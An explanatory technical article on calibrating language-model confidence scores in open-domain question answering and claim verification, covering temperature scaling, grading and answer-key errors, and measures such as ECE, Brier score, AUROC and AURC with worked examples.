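# Confidence calibration in open-domain question answering and claim verification

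## What a calibrated confidence score is, and why open answers make it hard to get

A confidence score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a system assigns to its answer being correct. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct. Users can then treat an answer scored 0.95 differently from one scored 0.55. The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right, because language models write wrong answers about as fluently as right ones.

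Researchers developed the standard calibration methods for classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Two common uses of language models differ from this kind of task. In open-domain question answering, a system answers factual questions without a supplied document or a list of options. In claim verification, it judges whether the evidence it finds supports a statement, refutes it, or leaves it undecided.

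### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote perfect calibration as a condition on probabilities:

P(correct | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a calibrated system makes 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 each, about 80 of them should be right. Calibration can only be judged over a group of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong, and neither outcome can show that 0.8 was the wrong score for it. Calibration also depends on which questions are in the group, so a system can be calibrated on trivia but badly overconfident on arithmetic.

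Calibration is different from accuracy, and a more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer image classifier of 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. The ResNet classified more pictures correctly, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, while LeNet's was close to its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE), roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 4.85% for LeNet and 16.53% for the ResNet.

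Calibration is also separate from discrimination, which is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Suppose two systems each get 600 of 1,000 questions right. The first scores every answer 0.6, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the 400 mistakes. The second scores every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98. Its scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they are badly calibrated because none of the answers scored 0.98 are right.

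The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an accuracy of 85% and an AUROC of 0.85 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on 5,000 trivia questions. The two figures need not match, and for the older GPT-3.5 on 14,042 multiple-choice questions they were 63% and 0.78. Neither accuracy nor AUROC measures whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right.

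### One question and one claim

"Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is a typical open-domain question. The reference answer is Michio Sugeno. A language model may answer from what it learned in training or search for evidence first. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) includes the search in its definition of the task, so the system has to find its evidence in an open collection of text.

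A typical claim is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." To reach the correct verdict, "supported", a system needs two Wikipedia pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another giving that county's rank by population.

*Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale* (Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that can serve both question answering and claim verification. A retriever scores every document in a collection and keeps the few that score highest. A reader takes those documents and the question or claim, and produces an answer or a verdict.

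Four datasets recur in research on these tasks:

- Natural Questions, from Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, holds over 300,000 real Google queries, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages where they could find one.
- TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, holds 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, with about six evidence documents per question.
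- SimpleQA, from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, holds 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, all of which tripped up at least one of four OpenAI model responses during collection. The Rosenblatt question is one of them.
- FEVER, from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, holds 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, often altering the meaning, and then labelled as supported, refuted or "not enough info". The Rodney King claim comes from there.

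Wei and colleagues considered Natural Questions and TriviaQA too easy for the models of 2024. Easy datasets are also a problem for calibration research, because they leave few wrong answers on which to test the confidence scores. Both datasets are still in use, though. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests on them and on a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA.

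Under FEVER's guidelines, annotators were not to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted merely because Wikipedia calls Shakira a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships. A FEVER verdict is therefore a judgment about what the evidence establishes, and its confidence score is the probability that this judgment is right.

### Temperature scaling, with three labels

FEVER's three verdicts form a fixed list, which makes them a convenient case for temperature scaling, the standard way to correct a classifier's confidence. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, z₃ into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before that step:

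qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + exp(z₃ / T)]

A classifier might give a claim logits of 4 for "supported", 2 for "refuted" and 1 for "not enough info". At temperature T = 1, which leaves the classifier's output unchanged, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. At T = 2 they become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140, so the verdict is still "supported", but with much less confidence. As T grows further, all three probabilities approach one third. As T shrinks towards 0, the top label's probability approaches 1.

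To choose T, a developer needs labelled examples that were not used in training. The developer picks the T that minimises the average of −log q over these examples, where q is the probability that the rescaled classifier gives to the true label. This loss is very high for confident mistakes, so an overconfident classifier ends up with a T above 1. The search is easy because the loss is a convex function of 1/T and has exactly one minimum if the examples include at least one misclassification, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. If there are no misclassifications, which could easily happen by chance in a small set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the classifier's confidence is pushed towards total certainty. A simple way to prevent this is to require T to be at least 1.

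Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest, so the method doesn't affect accuracy. Although it adjusts only one number, it reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% in experiments by Guo and colleagues, and it beat more flexible methods on most of their image datasets. It can still affect discrimination. With three or more labels, changing T can alter which of two claims gets the higher confidence, even though the order of the labels within each claim stays fixed.

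A developer who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. Because the sum runs over every label, the method assumes that all the labels can be listed. It also assumes that the labels are mutually exclusive, that the true label is on the list, and that a prediction can be checked simply by comparing it with the true label.

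### What breaks when any string can be an answer

A language model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. This defines a probability distribution over wordings, but users care about the answer, however it is worded. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The answer's probability is split among these wordings, so a model that is certain of Paris can still give each one a low probability.

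The effect of wording can be huge. Jiang, Araki and colleagues, in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, report a reading question whose correct answer was "devoted". The model gave that word a probability of 0.04, and gave the paraphrase "dedicated" 0.94. (Together with two further paraphrases the figures add up to more than 1, so they cannot be shares of one distribution over strings. They do show how far a choice of synonym can move a score.)

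Temperature scaling cannot fix this because it would require a sum over all possible answers, which has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible strings of five tokens. A developer could fit a temperature to the model's next-token predictions, but that would calibrate its confidence in each token, not in the whole answer. The two are the same only when the answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test.

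Open answers also make correctness harder to judge. "Mount Everest" should count as a match for "Everest", and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) has a language model decide such cases, using a prompt with similar examples. Jiang and colleagues left free-form answers out of their experiments because they found them too hard to grade. Any grading mistake affects the calibration figures, since calibration compares confidence scores with grades.

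Retrieval brings errors of its own. Dhuliawala and colleagues write the probability of an answer as a sum over the sets of documents that the retriever might return:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(documents | question) × P(answer | question, documents)

The reader's own confidence covers only the last factor. In their experiments on Natural Questions, the top ten passages contained the answer for 77% of questions. On the rest, the reader tended to be overconfident, probably because it had been trained only on passages that contained the answer.

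Their results also suggest roughly how much the fixed list matters. Applying temperature scaling to the reader alone cut ECE from 7.02% to 1.42% for claim verification, which has three labels, but only from 55.1% to 47.31% for a system that generates its answers as free text. These two systems also differ in other ways (the claim system had the better retriever), so the gap is only suggestive. For a third system, which picks a span from the retrieved text, ECE fell from 37.1% to 8.56%.

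Many commercial models also do not provide their probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the field for log probabilities as ignored in requests and always empty in responses. Microsoft lists log probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its cloud service. Developers quote an error message to the same effect in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, although one of them still got some values from GPT-5.1. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum, J_Kvt reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had supplied them. Forum posts are weak evidence about any one model, but anyone who builds on these services has to plan for receiving only text.

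### Three ways to make the answers finite

Nearly every method for scoring open answers gets back to a finite list in one of three ways: it restricts the model to a candidate set, it merges wordings into semantic classes, or it asks only whether a given answer is right. Suppose a model responds to the Rosenblatt question with these probabilities, which are invented for the example:

| Output | Probability |
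|---|---|
| "Michio Sugeno" | 0.24 |
| "It was Michio Sugeno." | 0.20 |
| "Sugeno" | 0.06 |
| "Geoffrey Hinton" | 0.12 |
| "John Hopfield" | 0.04 |
| thousands of other strings, all with tiny shares | 0.34 |

With a **candidate set**, the developer draws up a short list of possible answers and divides each answer's probability by the total for the list. If the list is "Michio Sugeno", "Geoffrey Hinton" and "John Hopfield", the total is 0.40, and Sugeno's probability becomes 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60. Temperature scaling now works as before, and T = 2 would lower the 0.60 to 0.47. When a passage of text is available, Jiang and colleagues build the list from it. They take the most likely first tokens that occur in the passage, extend each into longer spans, and keep the most probable spans.

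The score depends heavily on which candidates are on the list. If Sugeno is missing, Hinton gets 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75, a confident score for a wrong answer. Wording still matters too. If the list has "Sugeno" instead of the full name, the right answer drops to 0.27 and Hinton scores highest, at 0.55. Jiang and colleagues reduce this effect by translating each candidate into another language and back to get paraphrases, then adding up the probabilities of all its versions.

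**Semantic classes.** A semantic class contains all the wordings that give the same answer to the question. Its probability is the sum of theirs, so here the Sugeno class gets 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.50. Nakkiran and colleagues show that grouping answers this way turns the language model into an ordinary classifier, with semantic classes as its labels, so the usual definition of calibration applies. A developer can estimate a class's probability without listing every wording or having access to the model's probabilities. They can ask the same question 100 times, sort the responses by meaning and count them, and about 50 should name Sugeno.

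Sorting answers by meaning requires a tool, usually another language model, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) warns that the sorting can introduce errors. A more basic limit is that a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times out of 100. The frequency of a class of answers measures agreement, not correctness, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) state in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*.

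The developer can instead fix one answer and ask the model whether it is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) does this with a prompt that contains the question and a possible answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability of the token for "True". The model now chooses between two options with a single token, however many strings could have answered the original question. For Sugeno, the score might be 0.70. If the service doesn't provide token probabilities, the developer can ask the model to write out a percentage, as Wei and colleagues did.

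Scores of this kind do not constrain one another. The same model could give Sugeno 0.70 and Hinton 0.60 in separate prompts, although at most one of them can be right.

The three scores for Sugeno differ because they measure different things. The 0.60 is its share among the rival answers on a list, and the 0.50 is how often the model would give that answer. Only the 0.70 is meant to estimate the probability of being right, as the definition requires, but any of the three kinds of score could match actual accuracy most closely over a few thousand graded questions.

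The yes-or-no question also makes checking an answer almost the same task as verifying a claim. "Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010" is a claim, and asking whether it is right means asking for a verdict on it. However, FEVER has a third verdict for claims that the evidence cannot settle, which a choice between "True" and "False" does not include.

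## Deciding whether an answer was right

Evaluators have to grade every answer before they can compute calibration. Test sets run to thousands of answers, so most evaluators use a program that compares each one with a reference answer. The program can mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, and the reference answer can itself be wrong. In the final figures, these errors look the same as errors in the model's confidence.

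### String matching, entailment models and language-model judges

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference answer or a listed alternative, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. It rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects many right ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that exact match treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers to a TriviaQA question. Correcting such mistakes by hand and dropping one disputed question raised one model's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909.

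Word-overlap measures are less strict. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the key, allowing gaps. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer's words in that sequence (precision) with the share of the key's words (recall). If the key is "Michio Sugeno", the answer "It was Michio Sugeno who received it in 2010" has a precision of 2/9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.36. The wrong answer "Michio Suzuki" gets 0.50, so any threshold between the two rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. Using recall alone solves this problem, but then an answer that lists several guesses, such as "Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield or Michio Sugeno", also scores 1.

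An entailment model is a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It handles paraphrases, but the result depends on the direction of the test. If the key is "June 24, 1896", a test of whether the answer follows from the key accepts the incomplete answer "1896". A test of whether the key follows from the answer rejects "1896", but it accepts a complete answer with a false detail added.

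The third option is to show a language model the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded, and ask it for a grade. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) switched to this method because exact match rejected too many right answers. It used GPT-4 as the judge for TriviaQA because GPT-3.5 often disagreed with a human evaluator.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven grading methods with human labels on 450 answers, four labels per answer. A prompted Qwen2.5-72B judge and AlignScore, a model trained partly on entailment data, agreed best with the humans. Most of the word-overlap and embedding measures did poorly, and some showed no agreement because of a badly chosen threshold.

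Few papers report error rates for their judges. Wei and colleagues read 300 of their ChatGPT judge's grades on SimpleQA and disagreed with two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of these answers wrong, but 15 of the 56 were right, so it had rejected about 1.6% of the right answers. This rate may differ for models' answers, which tend to be longer.

Judges do much worse when they have to compare a claim with a long document. Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check 100 biographical claims against Wikipedia articles. It labelled 20 of them "contradicted", but a manual check overturned 15 of those labels.

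To find out which kinds of response a judge has trouble grading, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had the SimpleQA judge grade each response ten times with highly random sampling, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Many were approximate numbers, half-refusals, or right answers with extra information. This procedure finds only inconsistent mistakes, so a judge that makes the same mistake all ten times will look reliable.

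### How grading errors turn into overconfidence

Let a be the model's true accuracy, m the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and f the share of wrong answers that it marks right. Then:

observed accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model answers 91% of questions correctly (a = 0.91), and the grader marks 5% of the correct answers wrong (m = 0.05) and none of the wrong answers correct (f = 0). The observed accuracy is 0.91 × 0.95 = 0.8645. If the model is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence is 0.91, so grading errors alone make it appear overconfident by 4.55 percentage points.

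Wrongly rejected answers lower the observed accuracy and wrongly accepted ones raise it, so the two errors cancel out when a × m = (1 − a) × f. With an accuracy of 0.91 and m at 0.05, f would have to be about 0.51, so on easy datasets wrongly rejected answers outnumber wrongly accepted ones. On a hard dataset with an accuracy of 0.30, and with m and f both at 0.05, the observed accuracy is 0.32 and the same model looks slightly underconfident.

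For a perfectly calibrated model, the formula also holds at each confidence score, with the score in place of a:

| Confidence score (= true accuracy) | Observed accuracy, m = 0.05, f = 0 | Observed accuracy, m = 0.05, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.905 |
| 0.80 | 0.760 | 0.770 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.500 |
| 0.20 | 0.190 | 0.230 |

With errors of both kinds, a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident at high scores and underconfident at low ones.

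Apparent errors are most misleading when the model was confident. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.99, about ten will be wrong. If the grader again rejects 5% of right answers (m = 0.05), it will also reject about 50 of the 990 right ones, so about five out of six apparent errors will be the grader's mistakes. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that reuses a stored answer when a new request closely resembles an old one. A human reviewer looked at 75 reuses that had very high similarity scores but that the benchmark labelled wrong, and judged 66 of them acceptable.

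Discrimination suffers too. Santilli and colleagues derive the effect on AUROC when grading errors are unrelated to the confidence score. Their formula simplifies to:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (u + v − 1)

Here u is the share of answers marked right that are right, and v is the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. With a = 0.91, m = 0.05 and f = 0, u is 1 but v is 0.66, because about a third of the answers marked wrong are right. A true AUROC of 0.90 is then measured as 0.77. The same shrinkage applies to every scoring method tested on those answers, so with enough data their ranking should stay the same.

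A step in a proof by Wang and colleagues implies that, if the confidence scores stay fixed, changing some share of the grades can move ECE by at most that share. They report ECEs between 0.17 and 0.61 on SimpleQA, and a judge with a 2% error rate could account for at most 0.02 of any of these. Grading errors matter more for the lowest ECE that Meyer and colleagues report, 0.029 on 99 questions, because three wrong grades could shift it by its entire value.

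### Faulty keys and ambiguous questions

Even a perfect grader gives wrong grades if the answer key is wrong. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, assuming that their judge had accepted no wrong answers. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed, or more than one answer was right. The question writers also had to word questions so that the answers would not change over time, for example by asking about a television character's partner in a particular season.

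Haas and colleagues found a higher rate of problems. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 SimpleQA questions left, and they removed another 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The rate may be higher partly because they had earlier favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a faulty answer key can make every model appear to fail. Any benchmark that selects for difficulty in this way risks collecting faulty keys.

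They also let numeric answers differ from the key by about 1% for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones, while small counts still had to match exactly. The original judge had rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the key was 2,111,578. On the same 1,073 questions, the new ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 56.5 to 58.4, so nearly two points of apparent error had come from the grading of numbers. (F1 here combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, and for this model the two are almost equal.)

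The problem is much larger in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question, using repeated attempts by several models as supporting evidence. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer key was wrong.

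That matters for calibration, but the finding that models are overconfident on this exam still holds. Wang and colleagues report ECEs from 0.44 to 0.81 for five commercial models on the original version. A 10-point gain in accuracy would leave most of that gap between confidence and accuracy.

Claim-verification datasets have the same weakness. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), researchers used four language models to flag suspicious labels in several of these datasets, then checked those labels by hand. They corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous claims into a separate set. That set is useful because people ask ambiguous questions, and calibration measured only on clear ones may not carry over.

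Some corrections to answer keys are debatable. One TriviaQA key gives ten as the number of Grand Slam titles won by the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model answered eight. Meyer and colleagues count the key as wrong, but Connors won eight titles in singles and two in doubles, so either number could be right, depending on how the question is worded.

### Declined answers

Wei and colleagues grade "I don't know" as "not attempted", separately from right and wrong answers. How an evaluator treats this grade can matter more than any judge error. In tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions. Its accuracy was 54.1% on those and 19.2% on the full set. Evaluators should normally measure calibration on attempted answers, because a refusal contains no answer to check the confidence score against. They should also report the share of refusals, since a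 model that declines often may be scored on an easier set of questions.

Graders also need a rule for when a hedged response counts as an attempt. Haas and colleagues grade a hedged response if it eventually commits to one answer, and count it as not attempted if it lists several possibilities without choosing. Responses that don't choose probably tend to have low confidence scores, so marking them wrong instead would make the scores look better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

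### When grading errors follow the score

So far we have assumed that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score. If they are related, they can wrongly make one scoring method look better than another, and collecting more data won't fix this.

Answer length is the best-documented cause. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. ROUGE-L's F1 also penalises length, as the Sugeno example showed. A long correct answer then gets a low confidence score and is graded wrong, so the low score appears justified. Santilli and colleagues tested this by using length itself as a confidence score. Length was competitive with serious methods under word-overlap and embedding graders, but came last under the language-model judges.

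Language-model judges could have subtler biases. If a judge is more likely to accept wrong answers written in an assured style, and the model being tested states high confidence when it writes that way, the judge will mark some confident mistakes as correct. This would hide overconfidence and inflate AUROC. Santilli and colleagues name vocabulary and writing style as possible causes of such bias, but they didn't measure them.

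The risk is greater when the same model groups the sampled answers by meaning and then grades them. One SimpleQA question is about the exact date the Colombian municipality of Tipacoque was established, and the reference answer is 28 November 1968. Suppose a model is sampled ten times and answers "18 November 1968" six times and "28 November 1968" four times. A careful judge separates the two dates, so the most common answer gets a confidence score of 0.6 and is marked wrong. A judge that overlooks the day groups all ten answers together, gives them a score of 1.0, and then marks the result right. A separate, stricter grader would have exposed the inflated score.

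Tian and colleagues used this design for one of their methods, with a single equivalence check for both jobs. Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model for both jobs, although they expect good judges' low error rate to limit the harm.

A judge may also grade its own answers, as GPT-4.1 did in both *SimpleQA Verified* and *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a test of systems that search for evidence over many steps. Having the answer key in the prompt helps, because the judge doesn't need to know the answer itself. It could still be too lenient toward its own phrasing, and a second judge from another developer would be an inexpensive check.

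### Auditing the grader

An evaluator should start by reading the high-confidence answers that the grader marked wrong. There are usually few of them, and many may be grading mistakes. But checking only these answers biases the result, because each correction can only raise the measured accuracy. Meyer and colleagues, for example, inspected only answers marked wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) similarly notes that its count of bad labels is a lower bound because it checked only flagged labels.

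The audit also needs a random sample of answers marked right. Suppose a grader marks 864 of 1,000 answers right and 136 wrong. An auditor reads all 136 and finds that 46 were right, which raises the estimated accuracy from 0.864 to 0.91. The auditor then reads 100 of the 864 and finds two wrong. At that rate, about 17 of the 864 are wrong, and the estimate falls to 0.893. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so a larger sample is worth the effort when the calibration error under study is only a few points.

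The auditor should not see the confidence scores. The sample should include answers from every score range, because mistakes can be concentrated among the highest-confidence answers without this showing in the average error rate.

The published result should give m and f separately. In this example, m is 46/893, or about 5%, and f is 17/107, or about 16%. It would be accurate to report that only 2% of the "right" grades were mistaken, but readers would not learn that the grader had accepted about one in six wrong answers.

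## Measuring calibration, and what each measure misses

Once every answer has a confidence score and a grade, an evaluator can calculate how well the two match, but few model developers publish the result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Researchers who do measure calibration mostly report expected calibration error (ECE), which does not measure discrimination, meaning how well confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

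Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets four right. Scorer A gives every answer a score of 0.4. Scorer B gives the four right answers 0.9 and the six wrong ones 0.3. B is more useful, because a user who trusts only scores above 0.5 accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and plots one point per bin. The horizontal position is the bin's average confidence, and the height is the share of the bin's answers that are right. If the confidence scores are calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

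Scorer A has a single point on the diagonal, at (0.4, 0.4). Scorer B has one point above the diagonal, at (0.9, 1.0), and one below it, at (0.3, 0). The diagram should show how many answers each bin holds, or readers won't notice that all of A's answers are in one bin.

ECE reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

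ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

The ECE is |0.4 − 0.4| = 0 for A and 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22 for B. A therefore gets the better ECE, even though it is a useless scorer.

ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If the evaluator puts all ten answers into one bin, B's average confidence is 0.54 and its ECE drops to 0.14, because underconfidence on the right answers partly cancels overconfidence on the wrong ones. The same cancellation can happen in any bin that contains both right and wrong answers.

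ECE can also change a lot when the scores barely change. Suppose scorer A gives the right answers a score of 0.401 and the wrong ones 0.399. With ten equal-width bins, the two groups fall into different bins, and ECE rises from 0 to 0.48.

### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, remove these jumps by replacing the bins with a moving average. Let fᵢ be the score of answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

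smooth ECE at width σ = ∫ |(1/N) Σ K(t, fᵢ) × (yᵢ − fᵢ)| dt, for t from 0 to 1

K is a bell-shaped weight of width σ, reflected at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls outside that range. At each confidence level t, the formula averages the differences between grade and score over the answers whose scores lie near t. It then takes the absolute value of each average and adds these up over all levels.

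The evaluator doesn't have to choose the width. The error never increases as σ grows, so there is exactly one σ at which the error equals σ itself, and that value is the smooth ECE. It is 0 for scorer A and about 0.20 for scorer B. For the version of A with scores of 0.401 and 0.399, it is only about 0.02. (Published figures need a careful look, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another measure of the same name that uses a fixed width of 0.01.)

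The jumps may be less of a problem on real data. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) compared binned ECE with their own smoothed version on image classifiers and found that the two stayed close. But image classifiers produce a continuous spread of scores, whereas a language model that writes out its confidence may use only a few round numbers, many of them exactly on bin edges. For systems with only a few possible scores, Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend giving each score its own bin.

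Smoothing leaves the main weakness in place, since scorer A still gets a perfect result.

### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and grade, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

Scorer A gets (4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.24, and scorer B gets (4 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.058. Lower is better, so this time the useful scorer, B, ranks ahead of A.

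To see why, it helps to split the Brier score into parts. If each distinct score has its own bin and a is the overall accuracy, then:

Brier = calibration term + a(1 − a) − separation term

The calibration term is the average squared gap between a bin's confidence and its accuracy. The separation term is the average squared gap between a bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy. With four right answers in ten, a(1 − a) is 0.24. Scorer A's calibration and separation terms are both 0. Scorer B has a calibration term of 0.058 and a separation term of 0.24, the largest possible. All of B's remaining error is therefore miscalibration, which a developer could remove by changing its scores of 0.9 to 1 and 0.3 to 0. Relabelling scores can't improve A in the same way, because A gives every answer the same score.

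The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For an answer with a probability p of being right and a score of c, the expected Brier penalty is:

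p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when c equals p, so the best score for an answer with a 40% chance of being right is 0.4.

Log loss is also strictly proper. It is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, so a single wrong answer with a score of 1 makes the average for the whole test set infinite. The Brier score is therefore more practical for models that often assign a score of 1.

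Brier scores from different datasets are hard to compare. On a dataset where 95% of the answers are right, a constant score of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks better than scorer B's 0.058. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the Brier score by a(1 − a), where a is the fraction of answers that are right, and subtracting the result from 1. A constant score equal to a then always gets 0, and scorer B gets 0.76.

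### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

To calculate AUROC, the evaluator compares the confidence given to every right answer with the confidence given to every wrong one, counting ties as half. The ten answers form 24 such pairs. Scorer A gives both answers in every pair the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Scorer B gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 1 even though it is miscalibrated.

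The risk-coverage curve is closer to how developers use the scores. Suppose a system answers only when its score reaches some threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered.

With scorer B, the risk stays at 0 up to a coverage of 40%, because the four right answers come first. It rises to 0.20 at 50% coverage, 0.43 at 70% and 0.60 at 100%. With scorer A, all the answers are tied, so any threshold accepts either all of them or none. Choosing among them at random gives an expected risk of 0.60 at every coverage.

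AURC is the area under this curve. With ten answers, it is the average of the risks at 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, which comes to 0.26 for B and 0.60 for A. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.26 when six of the ten answers are wrong, so some researchers subtract this minimum and report the excess, which is 0 for B and 0.34 for A.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. Suppose only one of the ten answers is wrong. If it has the highest score, it adds 0.29 to AURC, because it is the only answer at 10% coverage, one of two at 20%, and so on. If it has the lowest score, it adds 0.01. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted mistakes by the total number of questions, including those the system declined. The same mistake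 then adds 0.10 at the top of the ranking and 0.01 at the bottom. This changed the ranking of scoring methods on five of their six datasets. AURC's heavier weighting may suit a developer whose system will answer only a small share of questions, but in a general comparison it means a handful of answers can determine the result.

### How a constant score wins on ECE

Anyone can build something close to Scorer A by measuring the system's accuracy on one set of questions and giving every later answer that figure as its score. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, did this with an image classifier, using 10,000 pictures to measure accuracy and 40,000 to test the scores. The constant score had an ECE of 0.18%, against 2.59% for temperature scaling, but its log loss was worse, at 1.45 against 0.57.

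Chidambaram and Ge point out that several influential papers, including early work on question answering by Jiang and colleagues, reported only accuracy and ECE. A constant confidence score leaves accuracy unchanged and brings ECE close to zero, so readers cannot detect one from these two measures. Chidambaram and Ge do not dispute the papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they recommend that new work always report a proper scoring rule as well.

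Correction methods can unintentionally produce nearly constant scores. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) corrected Llama-3.1-8B's scores on TriviaQA with Platt scaling, which passes each score through a fitted S-shaped curve. ECE fell from 0.046 to 0.013, which is excellent on its own. But AUROC was close to 0.5 before and after, AURC stayed at 0.523, and the corrected scores had a Brier score of 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get.

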